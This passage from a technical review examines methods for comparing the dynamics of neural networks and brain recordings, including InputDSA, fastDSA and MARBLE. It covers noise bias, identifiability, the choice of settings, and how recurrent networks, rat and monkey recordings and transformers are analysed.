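The input-driven dynamics of the best agents were more similar to each other and clearly different from those of the worst agents. The intrinsic dynamics did not differ significantly between the groups. The inputs also excited more directions of the state space in the best agents. Huang and colleagues conclude that success in this task depends heavily on fast responses to wind and odour. They liken this pattern to the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that successful solutions resemble each other while failures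 vary.

The agents' behaviour complicates this conclusion. An agent that stays in the plume smells the odour often, while one that wanders off rarely does, so the two groups supply different data for estimating B. Replaying the same sequence of wind and odour signals to all ten networks would remove this difference. Huang and colleagues also applied InputDSA to recordings from rats that were accumulating evidence.

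### Networks with fixed recurrent weights

In the October 2026 preprint *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, Mai and Clarke looked for the same pattern in echo state networks. The recurrent part of such a network, called the reservoir, has fixed weights, and only the stages that read its activity learn. Mai and Clarke generated reservoirs with various community structures, selected 100 that differed widely in structure, and trained an agent with each one to control simulated walking and swimming bodies.

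They report that the ten most successful reservoirs had similar dynamics despite their different structures, while the ten least successful had dynamics that differed from one another. They take this to confirm the Anna Karenina principle. Structural distance was almost uncorrelated with the difference in reward. Across all 4,950 pairs of reservoirs, the correlation was at most 0.012 in magnitude in each of three tasks.

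Mai and Clarke argue that the task forces successful networks towards shared intrinsic dynamics. But training could not have changed these dynamics, because it left the recurrent weights fixed. Some reservoirs may have suited the task from the start. Alternatively, successful agents may move similarly and so receive similar inputs. A linear fit to nonlinear units depends on the states they visit, so similar inputs could produce similar fitted matrices even if the reservoirs differ. The ranking is also uncertain because each reservoir had only one training run and, as Mai and Clarke acknowledge, luck in training affects the reward.

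Subspace identification was numerically unstable on these reservoirs and produced joint distances above a million, so Mai and Clarke used DMD with control. This is a reasonable substitute because they could record every unit. However, their inputs included the agent's previous action, which the agent had computed from the reservoir's activity.

### When A and B cannot be separated

Feedback of this kind can make the two matrices impossible to identify. Suppose a unit follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), and the agent always responds with u(t) = −0.4x(t). The activity then halves at each step. Both A = 0.9 with B = 1 and A = 0.5 with B = 0 fit the recording exactly. Huang and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, along with synchronised states and inputs. The problem is less severe when the feedback is a nonlinear function of the state or the agent's actions are partly random.

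The input must also vary enough. If the unit x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) receives a constant input of 1, it settles at 2, and from then on any A and B with 2A + B = 2 fit equally well. The formal requirement, persistent excitation, is that the Hankel matrix of the inputs has full rank.

### Inputs that multiply the state

InputDSA models the effect of the input as added to the effect of the state. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not approximate systems in which the input multiplies the state. All their simulated networks with known answers had additive inputs. The nonlinear model of Vahidi and colleagues also adds a function of the input to a function of the state.

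The flip-flop task needs more than addition, because a pulse must erase the old memory as well as write the new one. For a single channel, the correct rule is

s(t+1) = s(t) + u(t) − |u(t)| s(t),

where u is −1, 0 or 1. With a pulse at a tenth of the steps, including the input gives B = 1 but leaves the eigenvalue at 0.9, as in the earlier autonomous fit, since the last term still has no place in the model. Even with the inputs known exactly, the fit wrongly suggests a fading memory.

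An input that only gates the state can escape detection entirely. Suppose a context signal s takes the values 1 and −1 at random, and a unit follows

x(t+1) = (0.7 + 0.2s(t)) x(t) + noise.

The unit keeps 0.9 of its activity in one context and 0.5 in the other. The best additive fit is A = 0.7 and B = 0, however many delays we include, because the effect of the context on x averages out. A unit that keeps 0.7 in both contexts gives the same fit, so the distance between the two units would be 0.

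Ordinary recurrent networks show a milder form of gating because the input is inside the squashing function. With tanh, a constant input of 1 pushes a unit towards saturation, reducing its sensitivity to small changes from 1 to 0.42.

A regression that includes products of inputs and states would fit both examples exactly (using |u|s for the flip-flop). But the number of terms grows quickly. With 50 state coordinates and 10 inputs there are 500 products, and each needs a coefficient for every coordinate it helps to predict. If the gating signal is a context that stays constant throughout a trial, it is simpler to fit a separate A for each context and compare the networks one context at a time.

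## Noise, limited data and the choice of settings

A fitted matrix depends on the network, the quality and length of the recording, and settings the researcher chooses, such as the number of delays and the rank. Errors from the recording and the settings carry over to the distance between two systems, and some do not shrink as the recording gets longer.

### Measurement noise looks like faster decay

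Suppose a unit follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + w(t), where w is random noise inside the unit. We record y(t) = x(t) + e(t), where e is measurement noise, independent from one reading to the next. Let S be the variance of x and N the variance of e. With a long recording, least squares estimates a as the covariance of successive readings divided by their variance:

estimate = aS / (S + N).

Measurement noise increases the variance but not the covariance between successive readings, because their errors are unrelated. The estimate therefore equals *a* times the signal's share of the total variance.

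If a = 0.9 and S = 1, the estimate is 0.857 when N = 0.05 and 0.72 when N = 0.25. The unit's activity decays with a time constant of 9.5 steps, but the two fits give 6.5 and 3.0 steps. The distance between the fits is 0.14, even though they describe the same unit. Two different units recorded without noise would be the same distance apart if they retained 0.857 and 0.72 of their activity at each step. A longer recording doesn't help, because each estimate converges to its wrong value.

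Adding delays removes part of the bias. With two readings per window and N = 0.25, the fitted eigenvalues are 0.845 and −0.32. The first is much closer to 0.9, but the second doesn't correspond to anything in the unit. With many delays, the leading eigenvalue approaches 0.9, while the spurious ones gather near a circle whose radius depends on the noise (about 0.41 for N = 0.25 and 0.16 for N = 0.05). The two recordings of the same unit therefore still give different matrices.

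Dividing the covariance of readings two steps apart by the covariance of readings one step apart gives a better estimate, a²S / aS = a, whatever the measurement noise. This estimate and subspace identification, which InputDSA uses, both rely on the fact that independent measurement errors in the past cannot predict future readings. Behrad and colleagues suggest adding noise-aware variants of dynamic mode decomposition to fastDSA but have not yet tested this.

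### Noise inside the system

The internal noise w, by contrast, also affects the unit's later activity, so it contributes to the covariance as well as the variance. Without measurement noise, the estimate remains a however strong w is. This explains why DSA did not distinguish units that differed only in internal noise in the tests by Nejatbakhsh and colleagues. In a companion test, they varied a from 0.1 to 0.9 and adjusted the internal noise to keep the variance at 1, and DSA did distinguish the units.

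Internal noise can also make a fit possible. If the first two-unit network starts at (1, −1) and receives no noise, its two activities stay equal and opposite. A fit to the recording can then recover only the eigenvalue 0.9, and not the eigenvalue 0.3 that governs the decay of shared activity. Small random pushes to each unit add some shared activity, so a fit can recover both eigenvalues. Ostrow and colleagues therefore see small amounts of noise as an advantage of working with single trials, since averaging over trials would remove it.

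More internal noise also increases S, which reduces the bias from measurement noise. But this benefit is limited in a nonlinear network, because noise strong enough to push a decision network from one attractor to the other produces a fit that describes the rate of switching.

### How the settings change a distance

Consider two units without measurement noise, one retaining 0.9 of its activity per step and the other 0.5. If we fit each from its present value alone, the distance is 0.4. Now use windows of two readings and keep only the leading pattern, which is the sum of the two readings. For a unit that retains a, the fitted value is

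(1 + a) / 2,

so the fits give 0.95 and 0.75, and the distance halves to 0.2. The sum changes slowly because successive windows share a reading. Even a series of independent random numbers would get a fitted value of 0.5. If we keep both coordinates, the eigenvalues are correct again (a and 0), and the DSA distance is 0.42. Long windows therefore need a high enough rank, or else the overlap between windows can make every system look slow.

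The distance also depends on the time step. If we record the same two units ten times as often, they retain 0.990 and 0.933 per step, and the distance without delays falls from 0.4 to 0.056. If we record only every fifth of the original steps, it rises to 0.56. Germain and colleagues compared six distances while varying the sampling rate of a simulated oscillating system, and only the two that use eigenspaces stayed low and almost constant.

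Fast sampling also makes measurement noise more harmful, because the noise still shrinks the estimate by the same factor, but over a much shorter step. With N = 0.25 and ten readings per original step, the fit for the slower unit implies a time constant of 0.43 original steps instead of 9.5.

Compressing the data before the fit can remove the difference between networks that a researcher is looking for. In the earlier pair of two-unit networks, the eigenvalue for shared activity is 0.3 in one network and −0.3 in the other, while the eigenvalue for the difference between the units is 0.9 in both. With equal noise in each unit, the difference between the units accounts for about 83 per cent of the variance. Keeping only the first principal component therefore discards the shared activity and makes the networks look identical.

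Nejatbakhsh and colleagues checked how many principal components they needed in their experiment with image-generating models. After rescaling, the Procrustes, stochastic shape and causal distances barely changed beyond six components. They did not check DSA this way, and ran it with nine delays and a rank of 10, so its failure to group the trajectories by prompt may partly reflect those settings.

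Two sets of coordinates with the same rank are not necessarily equivalent. Godara and colleagues point out that the singular value decomposition selects particular combinations of lags for each system, and that DSA does not account for differences in this selection. Two matrices of rank 20 may therefore describe quite different features of the recent past.

### Choosing the rank

A natural way to choose settings is to fit the model to some trials and measure its prediction error on others. Ostrow and colleagues recommend choosing the rank and number of delays by predictive performance, and report that the fit to their flip-flop networks was robust to these choices. The distances may have been less robust than the fit, because two models can predict equally well with different matrices.

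The prediction check should score only the newest reading in each predicted window, because with 75 readings per window, the other 74 already appear in the present one. The model should also predict better than the assumption that nothing changes. For a unit that retains 0.99 of its activity per step, that assumption explains 98.00 per cent of the variance in the next value, and the correct rule explains 98.01 per cent. The difference is clearer when predicting many steps ahead.

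Information criteria replace held-out data with a penalty for complexity. For a data matrix with n channels and T time points, Behrad and colleagues compute

AIC = 2k + nT ln(RSS / nT)
BIC = k ln(nT) + nT ln(RSS / nT),

where RSS is the sum of squared errors left by a rank-r approximation and k = r(n + T − r) is its number of free parameters. The researcher then chooses the rank with the lowest value.

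fastDSA uses singular value thresholding, a faster rule that Matan Gavish and David Donoho developed for removing noise from matrices. A matrix of pure noise has singular values that spread over a predictable range. The rule therefore estimates the noise level from the median singular value, multiplies the median by a constant that depends on the matrix's proportions (about 2.86 for a square matrix), and keeps only the patterns whose singular values exceed the result.

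Behrad and colleagues first tested this rule on the Lorenz system. They randomly projected its three variables into 128 observed channels, giving data with a true rank of 3. The rule selected rank 3, even with moderate noise. The curves of the information criteria bent sharply at rank 3 but kept falling at higher ranks, so taking their minimum would have selected too high a rank.

This is a fair test of whether the rule recovers the number of dimensions of a linear projection. Choosing a rank for an operator fitted to delays is harder, because the Lorenz system has no exact finite operator and so no correct rank. The theory behind the threshold also assumes independent noise in every entry of the matrix, whereas a Hankel matrix repeats each reading many times. Behrad and colleagues acknowledge that a rule designed for removing noise need not give the best rank for prediction. When they tried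 it on delay-embedded Lorenz data with two kinds of noise, it usually gave a rank near the point where increasing it further did little to improve the reconstruction.

The rule usually gives the two systems in a comparison different ranks, and fastDSA uses the larger. In a further Lorenz test, too low a rank quickly increased the error on held-out data, while a slightly excessive rank did little harm and sometimes helped. This supports using the larger rank for prediction. An excessive rank may do more harm when computing a distance, because every extra coordinate that contains mostly noise also enters the comparison.

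### The ring test at four noise levels

Behrad and colleagues then repeated the experiment that turns a line attractor into a ring, with white noise added to the recorded activity. At signal-to-noise ratios of 855, 213, 8.3 and 0.6, the rule selected ranks of 156, 174, 68 and 29. A bump's position requires only two coordinates, so these ranks probably reflect how many patterns in the delay-embedded data stand out from the noise. The rule can also overestimate the rank when there is very little noise, as its developers acknowledge for fastDSA. The median singular value then comes partly from the signal, and the threshold drops.

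All three versions of fastDSA detected the closing of the ring at every noise level. Kernel DMD followed by a Wasserstein distance between eigenvalues was less sensitive to begin with and became worse as the noise increased. This is good evidence that fastDSA can detect a large change in dynamics even when the noise is stronger than the signal.

The experiment does not address the bias derived above, because each run used a single noise level for all the networks. A test of that bias would compare two recordings of the same ring, with signal-to-noise ratios of 213 and 8.3, and check whether the distance between the recordings stays near zero.

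### Choosing the delays

No comparable rule exists for delays. Behrad and colleagues compared several methods for choosing the number of delays and the interval between them on simulated Lorenz data. The table gives the resulting model's error on held-out data, as a fraction of the data's size, for recordings of 1,000 samples.

| Method | Error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| BIC over a grid of settings | 0.000015 | About 6 s |
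| Heuristic based on projection and autocorrelation | 0.002 | About 0.25 s |
| Mutual information with false nearest neighbours, or Cao's method | 0.18–0.35 | Under 1 s |
| C–C method | 0.44–0.73 | About 10 s |

The methods with larger errors aim to reconstruct the attractor's shape, not to forecast with a linear model, so their errors do not necessarily mean they are faulty. The settings chosen by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gave the best predictions, but BIC often chose the largest number of delays in the search grid, so the grid's limit determined the choice. The faster heuristic performed unevenly across the Lorenz system's three variables. Behrad and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable for all tasks, channels and sample sizes.

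### When the settings decide the result

The most direct independent evidence on how DSA depends on its settings is unfavourable. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues ran DSA over a grid of delays and ranks on their three decision systems, which had matched means and momentary noise. DSA could fail when the delay and rank were poorly chosen, and its success in their main comparison depended on using the best-performing settings. They could identify those settings only because they already knew that the systems differed, which a researcher comparing two unfamiliar networks wouldn't know.

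In the 2023 tests on learning rules, arbitrary settings reduced accuracy moderately, from nearly 90 per cent at the main settings to averages of 81 and about 80 per cent across settings in the two datasets. These averages are still far above chance (25 per cent for four rules and 33 per cent for three classes), so the ability to distinguish learning rules did not depend on one particular setting, although some individual settings may have failed.

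Germain and colleagues used a safer procedure when they classified time series. They set aside 30 per cent of each dataset for testing and chose the balance between eigenvalues and eigenspaces by cross-validation on the remaining 70 per cent, so the test data could not influence that choice. They repeated this ten times with different splits.

### How much data a comparison needs

Even with perfect measurements, two recordings of the same system give slightly different matrices. For the unit that retains 0.9, the standard error of the estimate after T steps is about √((1 − 0.9²)/T), or 0.044 for 100 steps. Two recordings of that length typically give a distance of about 0.05, although the true distance is 0.

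The triangle inequality shows how such errors affect an exact DSA score. If Â_x and Â_y are the fitted matrices, and A_x and A_y are their values with unlimited data, then

|d(Â_x, Â_y) − d(A_x, A_y)| ≤ ‖Â_x − A_x‖ + ‖Â_y − A_y‖.

We can estimate the terms on the right. Whitening gives every coordinate the same variance, so if the prediction errors are independent over time, each entry of a fitted matrix has a standard error of at most about 1/√T. The matrix has r² entries, so its total error is at most about r/√T. With T = 10,000 windows, this limit is 0.1 at rank r = 10 and 1 at r = 100. Actual errors are often much smaller, because the windows overlap and most of the next window is therefore predictable. But a higher rank generally needs more data, and measured distances will tend to be larger for pairs that include a short recording.

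Formal guarantees describe the same compromise more carefully. The bound that Germain and colleagues prove for the Spectral-Grassmann metric combines two errors. One comes from regularisation, which damps directions in which the data vary little, and the other from limited samples. In the most favourable case, with regularisation strength γ and n samples, they are roughly

√γ and 1/√(γn).

Reducing γ makes the first term smaller and the second larger. They balance at γ = 1/√n, which gives the best-case rate of n^(−1/4). With 10,000 samples, γ would be 0.01 and each term would be 0.1, up to unknown constants.

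The theorem cannot supply an error bar for a particular recording, partly because of those constants and partly because it assumes independent samples. Successive readings of the unit that retains 0.9 of its activity at each step are so similar that 1,000 of them estimate its average activity only about as well as 53 independent readings. The theorem also assumes that the observed state determines the distribution of the next state. Measurement noise and unrecorded neurons both violate this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the bias they cause. It also requires the modes that the model discards to decay quickly, and faster as n increases, so the rank may need to grow with the length of the recording.

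### A procedure for reporting a distance

No formula gives the uncertainty of a score, so researchers have to measure it using comparisons whose answers they know. The following procedure works for DSA and, with small changes, for other distances between fitted operators.

1. Match the two recordings. Use the same sampling rate, number of trials, trial length, number of principal components, delays and rank on both sides. If one recording is noisier, add noise to the cleaner one until the levels agree, and report how far this moves the distance.

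2. Choose the settings by prediction on held-out trials, before computing any distance between the systems. Score only the newest reading in each window, predict several steps ahead, and compare the error with that of assuming no change. If the model does no better than this, its matrix is a poor basis for a comparison.

3. Measure a floor. Split each system's trials into random halves, fit a matrix to each half, and compute the distance between them. Repeat this for many splits. Use half the trials for the distance between systems as well, because fits to less data lie further apart. Split whole trials, since neighbouring windows share most of their readings.

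4. Measure a ceiling. Shuffle the time points of one system's recording and compare the result with the other system's real recording. Shuffling both would compare noise with noise and could give a distance near zero. The ceiling is a reference point and not a maximum. For example, without delays, a unit that retains 0.9 has a distance of 0.9 from shuffled data but 1.8 from a unit that reverses sign and retains 0.9.

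5. Repeat the comparison over a grid of delays, ranks and time steps. Report the distance, floor and ceiling for every setting whose predictions are nearly as good as the best, including settings that reverse the conclusion.

Phase randomisation gives a stricter ceiling than shuffling. It splits each channel into its frequency components and shifts the phase of each by a random amount, which preserves the channel's power spectrum. Using different shifts for each channel removes the relationships between channels, so the comparison shows how much of a low score comes from matching spectra alone.

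The shifts must differ between channels for this to work. If all channels receive the same shifts, the correlations between channels at every lag do not change. DSA's least-squares fit uses only these correlations, so the randomised recording yields almost the same matrix as the original, and the distance between the two is near zero even if the randomisation has destroyed the attractors.

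## Comparisons of neural recordings

Animal recordings make every step of a comparison harder. Researchers record different neurons in each animal, and Chen and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to match them one to one. A session often has only a few hundred trials, and the inputs from other brain regions are usually unknown. Nobody knows the true rule governing the circuit's dynamics either, so there is no known correct distance to check a score against.

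The number of recorded neurons can change a result by itself. Suppose neurons fire 5 spikes per second on average, this rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2, and we count spikes in 50-millisecond bins. The random timing of spikes then gives each count a variance of 0.25, while the changing rate adds only 0.01. If all neurons share the same rate, its changes account for 4 per cent of the variance for one neuron, 49 per cent for the average of 24 neurons and 92 per cent for the average of 300. If the rate's deviations shrink by a tenth at each step, the true coefficient is 0.9, but a least-squares fit without delays gives about 0.44 from 24 neurons and 0.83 from 300, although both samples come from the same circuit.

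### Rats committing to a choice

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, gave rats the same kind of problem as the evidence integrators. A rat heard randomly timed clicks from its left and right for up to a second, then turned towards the side with more clicks. Neuropixels probes recorded about 318 neurons per probe in each session, from six regions of the frontal cortex and striatum, across 12 rats and 115 sessions.

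Luo and colleagues used FINDR, a deep-learning method that estimates a low-dimensional vector field from the spikes and the click times, and found that two dimensions were enough. The field has an autonomous part, the motion without clicks, and an input part, the change that clicks add. In 27 sessions with enough neurons, trials and correct choices, the input part dominated early in the trial and the autonomous part dominated later. A version of FINDR that allowed only a pair of attractors, a line attractor, or a mixture of the two fitted the neurons' average responses less well.

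They then used a simpler model to estimate when the rat committed to a choice on each trial. In this model, clicks accumulate until they reach a bound, after which further clicks have no effect and the neurons represent the decision differently. The model located a moment of commitment in 34.7 per cent of trials. Behaviour supported the estimate, because clicks influenced the rat's choice before that moment but not after.

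Huang and colleagues applied InputDSA, the version of DSA that fits the effects of inputs separately, to four of these rats. They compared activity before and after commitment, using the numbers of left and right clicks in each 50-millisecond bin as the input. They smoothed the spike counts and reduced them to three coordinates with principal component analysis and Isomap, a nonlinear method that preserves distances along the data cloud. The fitted models had five delays and rank 6.

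Both the intrinsic and the input-driven dynamics changed at commitment. The distances Huang and colleagues show come from one rat over 21 sessions. After commitment, the fitted intrinsic dynamics lasted longer and the matrix for the clicks' effect became smaller. Across sessions from all four rats, the clicks' overall ability to move the state fell by a median of 48 per cent, as measured by the size of KKᵀ, where K is the controllability matrix. This measure depends on the square of the response, so if every response shrank equally, each would be about 28 per cent smaller.

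### What the rat result adds

Luo and colleagues had already found the shift with FINDR and supported it with behavioural evidence, so the conclusion does not depend on InputDSA. Their finding is a check on InputDSA, which gave a similar result with a much simpler linear model. The check is only partly independent because both analyses use the same recordings and the same idea of a commitment time.

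In describing how they divided the trials, Huang and colleagues refer to the commitment time that Luo and colleagues estimated for each trial, but a figure caption in the preprint defines it as the point where the trial-averaged trajectory curves most. Commitment times vary widely across trials, so dividing every trial at an average point would mix committed and uncommitted activity in both periods.

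Single-trial times have a different drawback: they are estimated with a model in which clicks have no effect after commitment. The model may therefore place the boundary where activity happens to stop following the clicks, even if the circuit's dynamics never change. A useful control would be to swap commitment times between trials of similar length and repeat the analysis. If the shift were just as large, it would not be specific to commitment.

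The smoothing could also bias InputDSA's fits. The fitting method can discard measurement noise that past readings do not predict. But the smoothing kernel has a standard deviation of 250 milliseconds, which spreads each random fluctuation over about ten bins, so past noise predicts future noise. If the kernel is the past half of a Gaussian, smoothing independent noise gives successive bins a correlation of 0.89. Both periods were smoothed in the same way, but the bias could differ between them if the signal became stronger relative to the noise as the decision developed.

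The periods were also short. A one-second stimulus has 20 bins, so if the rat committed halfway through, each period would contain only six windows of five bins. DMD with control, fitted to the same recordings, did not show a similar shift. Huang and colleagues are almost certain that unrecorded neurons explain the difference. Their simulations make that explanation plausible, but we cannot confirm from the recordings which fit is closer to the truth.

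They did not report a shape measure. A shape measure would probably have detected a difference too, because Luo and colleagues found that the population's activity moved in a largely perpendicular direction after commitment. This dataset is therefore a poor test of whether a dynamical measure can reveal what a shape measure would miss.

### MARBLE

Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2025), in *MARBLE*, introduced a method that compares small patches of a vector field instead of fitting one matrix to the whole recording. It works as follows:

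1. Group the trials by condition, such as the direction of a reach. Treat the change from each state to the next as an arrow attached to that state.
2. Connect neighbouring states in a graph, which approximates the curved surface on which the activity lies.
3. Describe the patch around each state by its arrow and by how the arrows change nearby, using first and usually second derivatives along the surface.
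4. Train a neural network to turn each description into a short list of numbers. Neighbouring patches should receive similar lists, and randomly chosen patches different ones.
5. Represent each condition or system by its cloud of lists, and compare the clouds by optimal transport.

The distance between two clouds is

d = min Σ γ_uv ‖z_u − z_v‖²,

where z_u and z_v are lists from the two clouds and γ_uv is the weight moved from one to the other. Gosztolai and colleagues call this a metric, but the squared form can violate the triangle inequality. Three systems represented by single points at 0, 1 and 2 have distances of 1, 1 and 4. Taking the square root fixes this.

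MARBLE has two modes. One compares recordings of the same neurons and keeps the direction of the arrows, while the other compares different networks or animals and ignores local rotations. In both modes, the distance depends on which patches occur and in what proportions, but not on how they fit together. Suppose one network has a single attractor, another has two identical copies of it, and all recorded states lie near these attractors. Both clouds then contain the same patches in the same proportions, so the distance would be close to zero.

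Simulations suggest that the patches still carry information that shape measures miss. Gosztolai and colleagues trained recurrent networks to decide whether a stimulus appeared in each of two periods, then varied the stimulus strength. MARBLE and CCA both separated two kinds of solution with different fixed points. Only MARBLE detected the gradual change in dynamics as the stimulus became weaker.

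### MARBLE on monkeys and rats

Gosztolai and colleagues also reanalysed two sets of recordings:

| | Reaching | Running on a track |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One macaque, 44 sessions | Four rats |
| Region | Motor and premotor cortex | Hippocampus |
| Recording | 24-channel probe | 48–120 neurons per rat |
| Task | Reach to one of seven targets | Run back and forth along 1.6 metres |
| Smoothing (standard deviation) | 100 ms | 10 ms |
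| Principal components kept | 5 | 5 |

In the macaque recordings, MARBLE arranged the seven reaches in a circle that matched the layout of the targets. The labels it received grouped the trials by reach but did not give the reach directions. Its distances between reaches had the same circular structure. Earlier analyses that used the reach directions had already found such an arrangement. On these recordings, regressing neural activity on reach direction also found it, but less clearly, and principal component analysis did not.

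MARBLE's representation also worked well for decoding movement. Three dimensions were enough to recover the final reach direction, while hand velocity required 20. MARBLE decoded velocity more accurately than both CEBRA, which received the reach directions as labels, and LFADS, which models spike trains with a recurrent network. Accurate decoding shows that the representation contains information about the movement, but it does not establish that two circuits follow the same rule.

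In the rat experiment, MARBLE learned a separate representation for each rat, which reflected the rat's position and running direction. Gosztolai and colleagues compared the rats directly by aligning pairs of three-dimensional representations with Procrustes analysis and measuring how well a linear map predicted one from the other. MARBLE's representations were more consistent across rats than those of a version of CEBRA that used only time, but less consistent than those of a version that used position and direction.

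This consistency score is therefore a shape measure applied to MARBLE's output, not MARBLE's own distance between vector fields. The shared task could explain much of the agreement, because any representation that captures position and running direction will look similar in all four rats. A harder test would compare rats that run along the same track but must remember different things. Gosztolai and colleagues did not apply CCA to these recordings, and its failure to detect changes in the simulated networks does not show that it would fail here.

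### Trained networks and fitted models

Several studies compare animals with networks trained to control a simulated body. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) reviews work that trained a virtual rat to imitate the movements of real rats. The activity of the virtual rat's control networks fitted recordings from motor cortex and dorsal striatum better than alternative models did. The review also describes networks by Almani and colleagues that control a simulated macaque arm. The activity of these networks correlated strongly with recorded activity during trained movements and predicted neural activity in new conditions.

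Predicting new conditions is much stronger evidence than fitting old ones well. But both results concern how well the networks' activity matches the recordings, and two integrators can produce identical activity while following different rules. A later version of the macaque model also uses neural data to shape the network, so some of its similarity to the animal is built in.

Researchers have also applied DSA to this question. Huang and colleagues list *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, a 2024 preprint by Olivier Codol and colleagues, among its applications. A low DSA distance between a network trained by reinforcement learning and motor cortex would need careful interpretation, because similar movements can give both systems similar sensory inputs and rhythms. The comparison should include networks that move equally accurately after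 a different kind of training, and it should also apply a shape measure to the same data.

Chen and colleagues applied DFORM, which searches for a smooth map between vector fields, to recurrent networks fitted to human functional MRI data. DFORM found limit cycles in these models that agreed well with earlier numerical analysis. This is good evidence that the method can locate cycles in realistic, high-dimensional models, but weaker evidence about the brain, because a cycle in a fitted model could come from the model's form or from errors in the fit.

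### Validation without a known answer

Perturbation experiments would be the strongest test. Huang and colleagues propose applying the same electrical or optogenetic stimulation (activating neurons with light) to a circuit and its model. For example, a brief push would distinguish a perfect integrator from a leaky one with the same trajectory, because only the perfect integrator would retain the push's effect. To validate a dynamical score, researchers could use it to rank several models by their distance from the unperturbed circuit, then check whether the closest models best predict the circuit's response to stimulation. The stimulation should be weak enough to keep activity near its usual states.

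Testing on held-out animals shows whether a result holds beyond the animals used to develop the analysis. Researchers should choose the delays, rank and smoothing using some animals and report the score on others. They should treat each animal, rather than each session, as the unit of evidence. Even if all four rats in the InputDSA analysis showed a change in the predicted direction, a one-sided sign test would still give a p-value of 1/16, however many sessions each rat contributed.

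To control for the effect of sampling different neurons, we can randomly split one animal's recorded neurons into two groups and compute the distance between them on the same trials. Both groups come from one circuit, so a large distance would show that the score depends heavily on which neurons we record. Distances between animals should be well above this level before we interpret them as differences in dynamics.

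Simulated circuits can provide the missing ground truth if they reproduce the limits of the recording. Luo and colleagues did part of this by confirming that FINDR could distinguish several arrangements of attractors in synthetic data. For the InputDSA analysis, one could simulate a circuit that stops responding to clicks at commitment and another that keeps responding. Both simulations should use the real click times and trial lengths and generate spikes for about 300 neurons sampled from a larger population. Commitment times should then be estimated, and the activity smoothed and reduced to three coordinates, as in the analysis of the real data. The false-positive rate would be the share of simulations of the second circuit in which InputDSA detects a switch.

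## Transformers and large language models

Language models are much easier to record than brains. Researchers can read every unit's activity, repeat any input exactly and inspect the weights. But dynamical methods need a series of states in time, and in a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, either the layers or the token positions can serve as the time steps.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a hidden state, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, and part of this update comes from earlier tokens through attention. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. We can follow one token's hidden state from layer to layer, which *Chaos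 in reason* (2026) calls a vertical trajectory, or follow the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer.

### Layers as time

If x_l is the hidden state after layer l, then

x_(l+1) = f_l(x_l).

Each layer has its own weights and therefore its own rule f_l, so a single fitted operator averages over many rules. Suppose the state is one number, the first layer doubles it and the second halves it. Starting from 1, the states are 1, 2 and 1, and the least-squares factor is (2 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.8. If we swap the layers, the states are 1, 0.5 and 1, and the factor is again 0.8. The fit does not distinguish the two networks, and neither layer in them multiplies the state by 0.8.

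The trajectories across layers are also short. A model with 36 layers gives 37 states per prompt, too few for the windows of 75 readings that DSA used for the flip-flop networks. More prompts would add trajectories without lengthening them. One token's hidden state is also not enough to determine its state at the next layer, because attention brings in information from other tokens.

Fitting a separate operator to each layer avoids the averaging. To compare two networks of equal depth, we could then look for one rotation C that aligns all the layers' operators at once:

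min Σ_l ‖A_l − C B_l Cᵀ‖².

All layers must share the same C. If we allowed a different relabelling h_l after each layer, any two stacks of invertible layers with the same width and depth would match perfectly, because we could always choose h_(l+1) = g_l∘h_l∘f_l⁻¹. Networks of different depths would also need a rule for pairing their layers.

### Tokens as time

The weights do not change between tokens, so the update rule is fixed if we treat each token as a time step. However, the state keeps growing because every layer stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is what they receive from it.

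An attention head, one of the units that carry out attention, outputs a running average if it weights all tokens so far equally. When a new token arrives after t others, the average retains t/(t + 1) of its old value, which is 0.91 after 10 tokens and 0.999 after 1,000. An operator fitted to this output would make the head's memory appear short in a short text and long in a long one, although the head is the same.

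Here the average and the token count would be a sufficient state, but no fixed-size state is enough for every task. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves that state-space models, which summarise the past in a fixed-size state, fail to copy their input unless that state grows in proportion to the input's length. For example, to copy 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the model must store about 15,600 bits.

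Each new token is also an input, so an autonomous fit, which has no input term, absorbs the regularities of the text. When the model generates the text itself, the effects of state and input are hard to separate, although sampling tokens randomly helps. Always choosing the most probable token makes the whole system autonomous, but a tiny change in the hidden state can then switch the chosen token. The update rule is therefore not continuous, and both conjugacy and Takens' theorem require continuity.

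| Assumption | Layers as time | Tokens as time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fails, because each layer has its own weights | Holds |
| Bounded state | Holds for a prompt of fixed length, if we record all its tokens | Fails, because keys and values accumulate |
| No input | Holds if we record all tokens | Fails at every token |
| Possible repair | One operator per layer, with a shared alignment | A fixed window of recent tokens, the same text for both models, and tokens as measured inputs |

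*Chaos in reason* uses such a window, defining the state as the hidden states of a fixed number of recent tokens. InputDSA could handle the measured inputs, but its additive model would miss part of the effect of attention, which multiplies quantities that depend on different tokens. Time steps also don't correspond between models that split text differently, as models from different families often do.

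### Delay embedding in small sequence models

Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, asked whether sequence models learn to reconstruct hidden variables from past readings. They trained one-layer networks to predict the next value of one variable of the Lorenz system from readings with added noise of variance 0.1. The networks were either GPT-style transformers or linear recurrent units (LRUs), with about 25 of each type at each of four sizes, from 10 to 100 dimensions. An LRU is a state-space model whose state follows a linear rule with matrices A and B, the same kind of rule that DMD with control fits.

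To test the reconstruction, they decoded the two unobserved variables from the sequence layer's output. They also measured how many of a state's 20 nearest neighbours in the Lorenz system were still among its nearest neighbours in the network. LRUs did well on these measures even before training. Transformers started much worse but gradually approached the LRUs' performance. Networks with better reconstruction also tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.76 for nonlinear decoding and 0.64 for neighbour overlap.

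LRUs also predicted slightly better. Adding noise increased their error by a larger percentage than it increased the transformers' error, and Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete conclude that LRUs are more sensitive to noise. But LRUs had lower error at every noise level, and because their error was smaller to begin with, the same absolute increase would be a larger percentage of it.

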